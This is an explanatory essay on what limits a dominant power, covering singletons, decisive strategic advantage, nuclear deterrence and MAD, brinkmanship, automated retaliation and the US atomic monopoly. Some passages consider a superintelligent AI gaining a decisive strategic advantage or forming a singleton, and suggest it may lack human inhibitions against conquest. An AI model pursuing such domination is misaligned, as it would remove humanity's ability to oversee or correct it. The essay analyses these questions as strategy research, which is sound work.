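# Limits on a dominant power: deterrence, mutual destruction and defence advantage

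## What would domination require, and what could prevent it?

A dominant power is an actor with far greater capabilities than any rival. It could be a state, a coalition, a group within a state or, in some forecasts, an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Many powers have dominated a region, but none has dominated the world. Global domination became a practical concern in 1945, when the United States was briefly the only country with nuclear weapons. Progress in AI has revived the concern because some researchers expect that whoever first builds systems that outperform people at most mental work will pull far ahead in weapons, intelligence gathering and industry.

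A power with a large lead cannot necessarily do as it likes. The weaker side may still be able to hit back, or an attack may ruin the attacker along with the victim. With some technologies, the usual example being encryption, defending takes so many fewer resources than attacking that greater wealth gives an attacker little advantage. Strategists and AI researchers disagree about whether any of these limits would hold against a sufficiently advanced opponent. Their vocabulary comes from Cold War nuclear strategy and from philosophical work on humanity's long-run future, which developed separately.

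### Singletons and decisive advantages

Complete domination is usually called a "singleton", a term that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's note *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The concept is wider than world government. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a global dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another. A singleton may contain many groups pursuing their own goals, as a liberal state does. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space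 colonies within reach.

Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) called the kind of lead that could produce such an order a "decisive strategic advantage". Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), written for an online reading group, follows the book in defining this as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. What meets this standard changes over time. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. The standard is also higher than the ability to destroy, since a state that could burn every foreign city would not necessarily be able to govern the survivors or be safe from whatever they built next. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a newer definition that makes duration explicit, the ability to secure one's preferred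 outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that AI could deliver this, because the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would be possible only under a demanding set of technical conditions.

It is unclear how large a lead domination would require. *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence), published in 2025, questions the assumption that the first to reach some level of AI capability could dominate everyone one step behind. The size of the lead may be what matters, and it may have to be large enough to undermine rivals' nuclear deterrents, for instance through new kinds of weapons. Rivals able to steal the leader's trained model would keep narrowing the gap. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who contributed a dissent to Grace's summary, doubted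 that a small group could get that far ahead. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. With $100 billion, the same team would need a hundredfold jump, and the argument is weak when applied to a superpower that starts with a quarter of the world economy.

An actor with such an advantage might not use it. The United States did not try to conquer the world during its nuclear monopoly, and Bostrom's book gives several reasons why human organisations hold back. They dislike risking what they already have, and they follow moral rules. People plotting to take power also fear that a smaller group among them will turn on the rest, and conquest is expensive and bloody. He thought these inhibitions might be weaker in a superintelligent AI, which could be a single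 agent with no factions and no natural limit to the resources it wanted.

The blogger Pimpale argues in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that the definition should include willingness to use the advantage, because a weapon its owner would never use hardly counts as one. A plague that killed 99% of humanity and spared a chosen few might suit a terrorist group but would be useless to a democracy. Patell and Guest separate having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it, and call using one to destroy another country's independent existence "trampling". Their separation is more useful for discussing limits, because rivals have to plan for what a leading country could do, since its intentions may change with its next government. It also distinguishes the threat of retaliation, which makes a country less willing to attack but no less able to, from a good defence, which removes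 the ability.

### Deterrence and mutual destruction

To deter someone is to persuade them not to act by convincing them that they would lose more than they gain. Suppose an attacker expects to gain G with probability p, and to suffer harm H in return with probability q. It has reason to hold back when qH exceeds pG. Deterrence by punishment raises q or H by threatening retaliation, as when the United States promised to answer a Soviet nuclear attack with one of its own. Deterrence by denial lowers p. For example, enough troops in the Baltic states to stop a Russian invasion would deter one by making it likely to fail. All four quantities are the attacker's own estimates, so a defender strong enough to stop or punish an attack can still fail to deter it if the attacker misjudges them. Denial tends to be more believable than punishment, because soldiers under attack will fight, whereas a leader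 who has promised to punish may not follow through if doing so would invite further attacks.

Punishment also requires that something survive to punish with. In the 1950s many commentators assumed that almost any nuclear arsenal would do. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to make aggression folly, even for an enemy with ten thousand nuclear missiles. Albert Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, replied that the chance of one of those bombers surviving the attack on its base, even in a very strong shelter, was about one in a million. What deters is the capability to "strike second", and Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

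- affordable and reasonably safe operation in peacetime
- survival of the enemy's attack
- a decision to retaliate that reaches the forces
- enough fuel to reach enemy territory
- penetration of the enemy's air defences
- destruction of the target despite shelters, dispersal and evacuation

The attacker can study all six hurdles to retaliation and concentrate on the one the defender is least able to clear. A second-strike capability is the ability to clear them all and still do devastating harm. Missile submarines hidden at sea are the standard example.

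A first strike is literally the opening nuclear attack, but Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, said in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) that "first-strike capability" normally means the ability to eliminate the victim's retaliatory forces. An attack with that aim is a disarming strike. It is a form of counterforce, which means aiming at military sites such as missile silos and command posts. Countervalue means aiming at civilian sites such as cities and factories. The Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023) describes this division as standard in the nuclear literature. In McNamara's countervalue example, 400 warheads of about a megaton each would have destroyed over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 warheads.

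US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara used the term "assured destruction" for the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise attack. When both sides have this ability, the result is mutually assured destruction (MAD). From the later 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each expect to lose most of their large cities, whichever fired first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) credits MAD with limiting great-power conflict since the late 1950s, but notes that military planners never stopped considering counterforce attacks. Official US policy included both ideas. McNamara's *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson paired assured destruction with "damage limiting", which meant using both offensive and defensive means to reduce the harm an enemy could do. Enough damage limiting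 would eliminate the other side's deterrent, and McNamara wrote in the same memorandum that the Soviets seemed to view American forces as a potential first-strike threat.

Pimpale sets out what would let a would-be dominant actor escape mutually assured destruction (MAD). The actor could kill the victim's leaders before they order retaliation (a decapitation strike), or face leaders whom nobody expects to give the order. It could destroy the victim's weapons. Retaliation could also do too little harm that the attacker's rulers care about, either because missile defences and shelters absorb the blow or because the rulers do not care whether their citizens live.

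### When defending is cheaper than attacking

The offence-defence balance is the cost of attacking successfully compared with the cost of defending successfully, with a given technology. Castle walls favoured defence until siege cannon shifted the balance towards attack. The cost-exchange ratio is what one side in a particular contest must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. Wohlstetter used the idea to argue against proposals to protect bombers mainly by scattering them over more airfields. Each new base was expensive to build and run, and the enemy could cancel it by delivering one more weapon, which cost much less. If a base cost $100 million and the extra weapon $20 million (invented figures), the attacker would spend 20 cents to cancel each dollar the defender spent.

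A defence advantage exists when a weaker defender can hold out against a richer attacker. Suppose the attacker must spend r dollars to overcome each dollar of defence, and both sides put their whole budgets into the contest. The defender holds out as long as r is larger than the attacker's budget divided by the defender's. If r is ten, the defender can resist an attacker five times richer but not one a hundred times richer, so ordinary fortifications offer little protection against a power whose lead keeps growing. Encryption looks more promising because a slightly longer key can multiply the attacker's work many times over, though a newly discovered shortcut for breaking it could undo the advantage.

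### What each limit could protect

Retaliation, shared destruction and cheap defence overlap, but they fail in different circumstances. Retaliation can threaten an attacker with any harm the victim can inflict, even the loss of a single city, but it needs a victim who is still able and willing to act. Shared destruction depends less on anyone's decision, because an engineered disease could spread back to the country that released it, and smoke from burning cities could ruin distant harvests even if nobody fired back. But it restrains only attackers that fear the damage, and an attacker with a vaccine, or an AI system that doesn't need harvests, would have less to fear. Cheap defence works whatever the attacker fears, as long as the technology favours the defender.

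These limits also protect different things. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check on the ability of even very advanced states to impose their political preferences on weaker adversaries. He conceded that it does not end coercion. A country that deters an attack on its cities may still lose the freedom to choose its own policies.

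| At stake | Retaliation and shared destruction | Cheap defence |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The strongest case: a victim facing extinction has little to lose by firing | Helps only against the weapon it stops; encryption cannot stop a bomb |
| Territory | Good for the homeland, doubtful for a remote island | Raises the price of invasion and occupation |
| Independence | Weak against pressure in small steps, none of them worth a nuclear war | Protects private communication, but not trade or supplies |
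| Secrets | Weak: the victim may never notice the theft | Strong where encryption holds and nobody betrays the key |
| A share of future resources | Weak: the threat would be war over things nobody yet owns | Guards what its owner already holds and nothing beyond |

The last row matters most to writers who take a long view. A power that expanded into space could end up with nearly all the resources within reach while respecting every border on Earth. A promise of restraint would not necessarily help, because the one that Patell and Guest examine covers threats to other nations' survival but not lesser forms of pressure.

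Bostrom wrote in 2005 that wider use of cryptography may make it harder to form singletons that rely on strong centralised control. He still thought it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. His main evidence was the long growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He also expected better surveillance, including reliable lie detection, to help a singleton form. The historical trend is weak evidence, because it is equally compatible with a world that settles at two or three great powers. The point about cryptography is also narrow, because encryption would not hinder a singleton that formed by agreement or because everyone came to hold the same values.

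Bostrom also did not think that a singleton would necessarily be bad, a point on which people who agree about how domination would work disagree. A good singleton could stop arms races, prevent a wasteful scramble for space and keep a small group from seizing the gains of a technological breakthrough, problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a forceful version of this hope, in which the first holder of superintelligence compels all other AI programmes to stop. In return, it shares the peaceful benefits and promises not to interfere in other countries' affairs, but any limit strong enough to restrain a tyrant would also restrain this project.

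However, a singleton would also concentrate risk. When one state among many goes bad, others can overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers. If a singleton went bad, there would be no other states to do this, and Bostrom thought that surveillance and mind control might make it permanent. Rival powers can still decide to unite later, unless they first fight a war that a singleton would have prevented.

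## How can a weaker side's threat of retaliation restrain a much stronger one?

A weaker country could not win a war against a dominant power, but it may still be able to deter an attack. How much retaliation it must threaten depends on what the attacker stands to gain and lose, and only indirectly on which side is stronger.

### The break-even chance of retaliation

If only retaliation can turn an attack's gain into a loss, the attacker can expect to gain only when the chance of retaliation is below a threshold. Let G be the gain if the victim does not retaliate, L the attacker's net loss if it does, and r the chance of retaliation. The attacker's expected net gain is (1 − r)G − rL, which is positive only if r is below G/(G + L).

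If an attacker would lose twenty times as much from retaliation as it could gain from the attack (L = 20G), the break-even point is 1/21, or 4.8%, so a chance of retaliation of about one in twenty is enough to deter it. If L is only five times G, the break-even point rises to 17%. The formula doesn't include the number of weapons on either side, so a stronger attacker benefits from its strength only if it can lower r, for instance by destroying the victim's missiles, or lower L by protecting its own cities. A larger prize also raises the break-even point. Permanent control of the world might be worth far more to its holder than any past conquest, and if G were as large as L, the defender would need a 50% chance of retaliating.

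Denis Healey, Britain's defence minister from 1964 to 1970, also gave a figure of 5%, though not as a measurement. Lauren Sukin, writing on the American nuclear guarantee to Britain, quotes his remark that 5% credibility was enough to deter the Russians but that reassuring the Europeans took 95%.

An attacker will rarely know r. If it cares only about average results, this makes no difference, since believing that r is equally likely to be 0% or 10% amounts to believing that it is 5%. But many people dislike not knowing the odds. The economist Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that they then act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than their own best estimates. An attacker that gives four-fifths weight to its best guess of 2% and one-fifth to a worst case of 20% would act as though r were 5.6% and hold back.

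A defender cannot rely on this, because the attacker chooses when to strike. If r is zero on some days and 10% on others, and the attacker can tell which is which, it will wait for a day when r is zero. Wohlstetter complained that military commentators confused the defender's uncertainty with the attacker's. One of his examples was Robert Brooke-Popham, the British commander in the Far East, who told reporters on 3 December 1941, less than a week before Japan attacked, that Japan's uncertainty was reassuring.

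The formula also assumes that an attacker who waits will not be attacked. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, dropped that assumption. Let q be the attacker's estimate of the chance that its rival will strike first if the attacker waits, and D the harm from that strike. The expected harm from waiting is then qD, and attacking is the better choice when q exceeds (rL − (1 − r)G)/D, which Ellsberg called the "critical risk". With L = 20G and D = 40G, a 50% chance of retaliation gives a critical risk of 24%, while a 10% chance gives one below 3%. A 10% chance of retaliation is about twice what is needed to deter an attacker who expects no first strike, but it could fail against one who sees even a small chance of being struck first.

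A weaker side can make itself less safe by buying the wrong weapons. Ellsberg's example was a plan to station fixed, unprotected and slow-firing American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could have destroyed most of them in a surprise attack, so they would have added little to the threat of retaliation. But they would have done great damage if the United States had fired first, which would have given Soviet leaders a new reason to attack first. Submarines and well-protected missiles avoid this problem because they add much more to retaliation than to a first strike.

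### What the threat depends on

For a threat of retaliation to work, five things have to be true:

- Some of the defender's forces survive the attack.
- Someone with the authority to order retaliation is alive and can reach those forces.
- The attacker believes that this person would give the order.
- The defender can tell who attacked. This is easy with a missile fired from land, and may be hard with an engineered disease or sabotage of a command network.
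- The attacker has something it could not bear to lose, and the surviving forces can reach it. An AI system with no cities or citizens might have little of this kind.

The first four determine r. If they are independent, r is the product of their probabilities, so a 50% chance of each would give an r of about 6%. That is still enough when L = 20G. But if any one of the four has zero probability, r is also zero.

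Wohlstetter's essay shows that a country can own weapons and still fall far short of these conditions. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and a single Soviet missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy it on the ground. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one. About 4% of American bombers were in the air at any time, according to the public record, and some of those carried no bombs. Many people believed the figure was a third.

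Weapons that survive must also do enough damage. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton bombs could destroy half the population of an unprotected city of 900,000. Destroying the same share would take about 60 bombs if the inhabitants had strong blast shelters, and might take more than a thousand if the shelters were in deep rock. He also noted that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered well. Its leaders might accept a smaller loss if the alternative looked worse, such as a revolt spreading from eastern Europe into Russia itself.

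These figures date from the bomber age, and missile submarines later solved some of the problems. The argument still applies to small arsenals. Wohlstetter accepted that a minor power could deter an attack on itself by threatening less retaliation than the United States would need to threaten. But it would also have less money, and America's European allies were much closer to Soviet weapons.

### Why carry out a threat that has already failed?

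Even if the victim's forces survive and a leader is alive to command them, retaliation would kill millions of people without undoing the attack. If the attacker has hit only air bases and missile silos, the victim still has its cities and would probably lose them by firing back. An attacker who foresees this may not believe the threat. The problem is worst for a weak country facing a strong one that is careful to leave it something to lose.

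Leaders also cannot be sure in advance how they would respond to an attack. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* describes experiments in which many people chose not to launch when "no launch" was listed as an option, but most chose some form of retaliation when it was not, even if they were deeply uneasy about it.

In a 1959 lecture, later printed as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) listed four ways to make a threat believable when carrying it out would harm the threatener. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure of what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. Ellsberg observed that Hitler really was irrational.

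The best-known answer came from another economist, Thomas Schelling, in *The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance* (Schelling, 1980), a chapter first published in 1960. Schelling began from the rule that a threatener should say it will act, not that it may. A threatener who says it "may" act still has a choice, and the opponent can guess what it will choose. The exception is a threat whose outcome the threatener does not fully control. Nobody believes a man in a rowing boat who says he will drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows. He is much more convincing if he starts rocking the boat, because it might tip over whether he wants it to or not.

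Brinkmanship is the deliberate creation of a risk that war may start even if both governments want to avoid it. Schelling's purest example was a box containing a roulette wheel, which has a small, known chance each day of starting a total war and which nobody can switch off until the opponent complies. In real crises, the risk arises because armies go on alert, messages go astray and officers panic. Schelling compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper further down, on which either side may slip and drag the other along.

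This suits a weaker side because it does not have to convince anyone that it would choose suicide, only that the chance of losing control, r, is about 5%. A risk of 1% a week would add up to that in about five weeks. Schelling imagined a European country with a modest nuclear force ordering the Soviet Union out of Hungary. The Soviets would ignore a threat of all-out attack, so the country might instead send over one missile a day, each carrying a nuclear weapon set to explode at random, until the danger of general war became too much for Moscow. He offered this as an analogy, not as advice. It also shows why forcing a strong power to withdraw is harder than keeping it out, since the weaker side has to create the danger itself and then live with it.

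Both sides share the risk of nuclear war, so the outcome depends on which can tolerate more of it. If a country values winning the dispute at V and would lose D in a nuclear war, it should accept a risk k of war rather than concede as long as k is below V/(V + D). A defender that thinks losing its independence would be half as bad as nuclear war should accept a risk of up to a third. An aggressor that values the prize at a twentieth of its loss in a nuclear war should stop at about 5%.

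The political scientists Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz argued that once each side can devastate the other with nuclear weapons, extra weapons matter little and the side that cares more should prevail. NATO, whose conventional forces were weaker than the Soviet Union's, planned on this basis. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press write in *Foreign Affairs* that it planned to answer an invasion with nuclear strikes meant to frighten Soviet leaders into a ceasefire rather than to change the military balance. When critics asked why the Soviets would give in first, strategists answered that NATO would have more at stake because it would be fighting a defensive war.

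If each side knew how much risk the other would accept, the less willing one would give way at once and there would be no crisis. Robert Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, therefore modelled a crisis as a series of bargaining moves between states that are unsure of each other's resolve. A determined defender can still lose such a contest if it overestimates its opponent's resolve.

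Powell later objected that brinkmanship theory gave military strength almost no role, largely by assumption. In some real crises, using more force improved leaders' chances of winning but raised the risk of nuclear war. Powell (2015) added this trade-off to the model in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* and found that the more likely the defender was to have greater resolve, the less force the challenger used. On this account, a weak country's determination can limit how much force a dominant power uses, even if it does not prevent the attack. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) likewise models states that fight a conventional war knowing that it could become nuclear by accident.

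Historical evidence gives less support to the view that the size of an arsenal does not matter. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Matthew Kroenig (2013) studied 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. This held after he controlled for conventional strength, and he found only some support for the idea that political stakes affect the outcome. The result makes sense if the better-armed side expects to suffer less in a nuclear war (a smaller D) and therefore tolerates more risk. But 52 pairs is a small sample, and crises with several participants count more than once.

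By contrast, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017) argue in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, that nuclear weapons are poor tools for forcing concessions. The two positions are easier to reconcile on outright attack, because Kroenig's data are about winning disputes, which is much easier than attacking a nuclear-armed country and escaping retaliation.

### Misperception, accident and irrational leaders

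Waltz thought nuclear deterrence rested on easy calculations of what one country can do to another. His view is reasonable for L, since anyone can estimate what a bomb does to a city, but much less so for r, which depends on what a frightened government would decide.

Governments may mean different things by deterrence. Luba Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, compares Western ideas of deterrence with the Russian concept of "strategic deterrence", which combines military and non-military pressure continuously in peace and war. A Russian move intended as a warning could look to NATO like the start of an attack. Zatsepina calls this inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately and the other reads more into the action than the first side intended. Her evidence comes from doctrine and official statements, so it shows how such a mistake could happen but not how often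 to expect one.

Fear of surprise attack can make misperception much worse. Schelling compared it to a householder and a burglar who meet with guns in their hands. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side, striking first 0.5, being struck −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. He then gave each side some chance of attacking irrationally. The danger in the model jumps suddenly instead of rising gradually as the two sides' fears feed on each other. With a 20% chance on each side, both still prefer to wait, but once either side's chance passes 50%, both attack. Schelling concluded that a country may gain by visibly reducing its own ability to achieve surprise, or even by paying for its opponent's warning system. A dominant power that wanted to keep a nervous rival calm would have the same reason to do so.

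Keeping forces dispersed and on high alert so that they can retaliate also makes accidental war more likely, as Wohlstetter acknowledged. He praised the "fail-safe" rule, under which American bombers that took off on a warning would turn back unless they received an order to continue. If the rule had been to continue unless recalled, a single crew that missed the recall message could have started a war.

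The absence of any nuclear war between nuclear powers is weaker evidence than it looks for Waltz's 1988 claim that the probability of major war between them approaches zero. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, there would still have been a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one.

Deterrence may also fail against leaders who do not weigh costs against gains, and Wohlstetter accepted that it is aimed at a rational enemy. Desperate leaders may be more common than irrational ones. Even a high chance of retaliation may not deter a ruler who expects to lose power, and perhaps to die, unless a gamble succeeds.

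### Automatic retaliation

If a machine retaliated automatically, the victim's reluctance to fire back would no longer matter. Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, took this idea to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He described a "doomsday machine" that would destroy all human life if its sensors detected a forbidden attack. Kahn meant it as a thought experiment and did not want anyone to build one. The machine would raise r almost to certainty and L to everything the attacker has. However, a single fault could kill everyone, and the owner could not choose a smaller response to a smaller attack.

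The Soviet Union built a more modest system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which may still exist in some form. *Delegating Destruction* (Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once activated, Perimeter monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. Because that official still had to decide whether to launch, Perimeter addressed a broken chain of command more than a lack of will to retaliate.

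Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether full automation would make a nuclear threat more believable. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft on their way. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

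| Participants | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% without automation |
| About 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | Higher with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant |
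| 117 British MPs, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower with automation |

The second survey was a harder test because it dropped a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Each MP read both versions in random order because there were too few MPs to split into groups.

Automation made the MPs more willing to back down, which is puzzling because it did not make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, which would fit Ellsberg's account of how people act when they do not know the odds. Or MPs may have thought that an unprecedented threat would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down.

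The experiment tested a threat by an aggressor, so it is only indirect evidence about a victim's threat to retaliate. It also suggests that people do not follow the simple formula closely. In the first survey, 42% to 47% of the public supported defying Putin despite an explicit nuclear threat. That may be because he threatened to use as few as one weapon and because Britain has promised to defend Estonia.

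Automating retaliation may make the threat more credible, but it also creates a risk of launching on a false alarm. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and did not pass the warning on. An automatic system connected to those sensors might have launched. Perimeter was safer in this respect because it waited for actual explosions, whereas the system in the survey would react to signs of a launch. Hackers could also trigger an automatic system or disable it. In the first survey, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of a mistaken launch by more than 13 points but made no significant difference to the MPs' estimates.

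As a rough calculation, suppose such a system cut the yearly chance of a nuclear attack from 1% to 0.5%, and that a war started by mistake would be as bad as one started on purpose. The system would then be worth having only if it launched by mistake less than once in 200 years on average. Nobody could establish this by testing, because there are almost no data from real nuclear wars. The United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not.

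The benefit of automation also depends on how good the deterrent already is. A country whose submarines give it a 50% chance of retaliating gains little from raising this to 100% if a 5% chance would be enough to deter an attack. Automation would help most where a few vulnerable missiles depend on a single command bunker, and such a country probably has poor warning sensors too.

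## How have much stronger powers behaved when little could deter them?

For four years after August 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. For roughly another decade, it could have done far more damage to the Soviet Union than the Soviet Union could have done to it. No great power since has had such a lead over its main rival, so these years are the best evidence of how a country behaves when nobody can retaliate in kind.

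### The atomic monopoly

The lead was smaller than it looked. Declassified American figures, and outside estimates for the Soviet Union, give these stockpiles:

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | about 120 |
| 1962 | about 25,500 | about 3,300 |

The fifty bombs of 1948 had a combined yield of about one megaton. Small bombs destroy more per ton than large ones, but even so, the whole stockpile could have devastated only about 1% of the area that McNamara's 400 one-megaton warheads could. The bombs were stored in pieces, and a trained team needed about two days to assemble one. Only about thirty bombers could carry them.

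American planners in the late 1940s did not expect atomic bombing to defeat the Soviet Union quickly. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, describes plans that treated the atomic bomb as a better way of doing what bombers had done to Germany and Japan. Pincher, a plan drafted in 1946, called for aircraft based in Britain, Egypt and India to attack Soviet industry while the United States mobilised for an invasion. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry and kill up to 2.7 million people. The committee did not expect the attacks to break the population's will, and warned that they might unite the country behind its government. The historian David Holloway notes that the next emergency war plan, Offtackle, assumed that an atomic offensive of this size would not defeat the Soviet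 Union.

The Soviet Union could also retaliate without atomic bombs. The United States itself was almost safe from attack, but its allies in western Europe were vulnerable. According to American studies, the Soviet army could easily overrun much of the region, and by 1948 the best that planners hoped for was a fighting retreat to the Rhine.

The American atomic monopoly did not make the Soviet Union obedient either. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a signal, though they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. He supplied West Berlin by air instead of forcing the roads open.

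### The argument for preventive war

A country starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later, whereas it launches a pre-emptive attack against an enemy that seems about to strike. Those who favoured preventive war in the late 1940s reasoned that no defence could stop every bomber, that the Soviet Union would soon have atomic bombs of its own, and that the next war would be total whenever it came. They concluded that it was better to fight while only one side had the weapon.

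General Orvil Anderson, who ran the US Air Force's war college, argued for preventive war in his lectures. He had also been the main author of an official report on the bombing of Japan, which argued that an enemy commits an act of war simply by building a force intended to destroy America. Admiral Ralph Ofstie recommended preventive nuclear war in a classified memorandum. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, told an audience in Boston that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war to force the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, which is close to the modern argument for a benevolent singleton.

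A version of the idea reached Truman through official channels. The board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini reported in December 1947 that attack would be the only generally effective defence, and that the United States must be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed these paragraphs so that Truman would consider them carefully, since the decision was political. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, wrote in a covering letter that a proposed law would make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack.

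Truman did not adopt a policy of preventive war. He wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." When Anderson recommended preventive war in a 1950 interview, the head of the Air Force removed him from his post.

It is hard to say how much support preventive war had. The strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Gentile quotes, recalled in 1959 that it had been a live issue only among "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), found that such thinking was much more common inside the government, and that it outlasted the nuclear monopoly because officials expected the American lead to disappear. Gentile also takes such thinking seriously, but he counts the Bikini board's proposal as preventive war when it was arguably closer to pre-emption.

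The fullest official statement of the objections to a surprise attack on the Soviet Union is in NSC 68, a strategy paper that State and Defense Department officials gave Truman in April 1950. The officials thought an attack would do great damage but would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces would then dominate most or all of Europe and Asia. They expected Western Europe to suffer terribly in the long war that followed, and many Americans to find such an attack repugnant.

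The military objections to preventive war weakened as the stockpile grew. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that an endless arms race might oblige the United States to consider starting a war at the most favourable moment. In December 1954 his government formally rejected preventive war. Pimpale emphasises the expected deaths, quoting Eisenhower's remark that there weren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets. But by then the Soviet Union had more than a hundred bombs and could have used them against American allies, though not yet reliably against American cities.

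The United States never had enough bombs to be confident of defeating the Soviet Union at a time when it had no reason to fear retaliation. Its restraint during the nuclear monopoly is weak evidence that a leader will hold back out of principle, because most of the people who found preventive war repugnant also expected it to go badly. A power with a far larger lead might face none of the military risks that worried Truman's advisers, leaving only the moral and political objections to an attack.

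### If a first strike had been safe

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines a Cold War in which neither side can protect its means of retaliation. In this scenario, ballistic missile submarines are easy to track, nuclear weapons are more fragile, so that one explosion destroys other warheads over a much wider radius, and missile launches are very hard to detect, so that nobody can fire back on warning. Whichever side strikes first utterly destroys the other and survives relatively unscathed, or can at least believe that it will survive. Bostrom thinks the mutual fear Schelling described could easily have led to all-out war in these conditions.

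He calls this a "safe first strike" and cites it as an example of a wider kind of vulnerability, in which technology gives powerful actors both the ability and a reason to devastate civilisation. That reason could be economic gain rather than fear. For instance, conquest might become profitable again if new manufacturing methods made land or raw materials much more valuable.

This is a thought experiment, and Bostrom gives no probability for it. He does note that both superpowers had reasonably secure retaliatory forces by the mid-1960s, and that American war plans before then leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. This suggests that restraint depended at least partly on the other side's ability to retaliate.

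The scenario describes two near-equals who can each disarm the other, and a dominant power is not in that position. In 1946 the United States had no reason to fear that Stalin would destroy it if it waited a week. It did have reason to fear the late 1940s and early 1950s, and a leading power whose rivals are catching up faces the same slower pressure. If its lead is growing, it can wait, and the argument from fear is much weaker.

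### Do nuclear threats win concessions?

A power that does not attack may still use threats to make others do something or stop doing something. Strategists call this compellence, as distinct from deterrence. If nuclear weapons were good for compellence, a country with a monopoly on them should often have got what it demanded.

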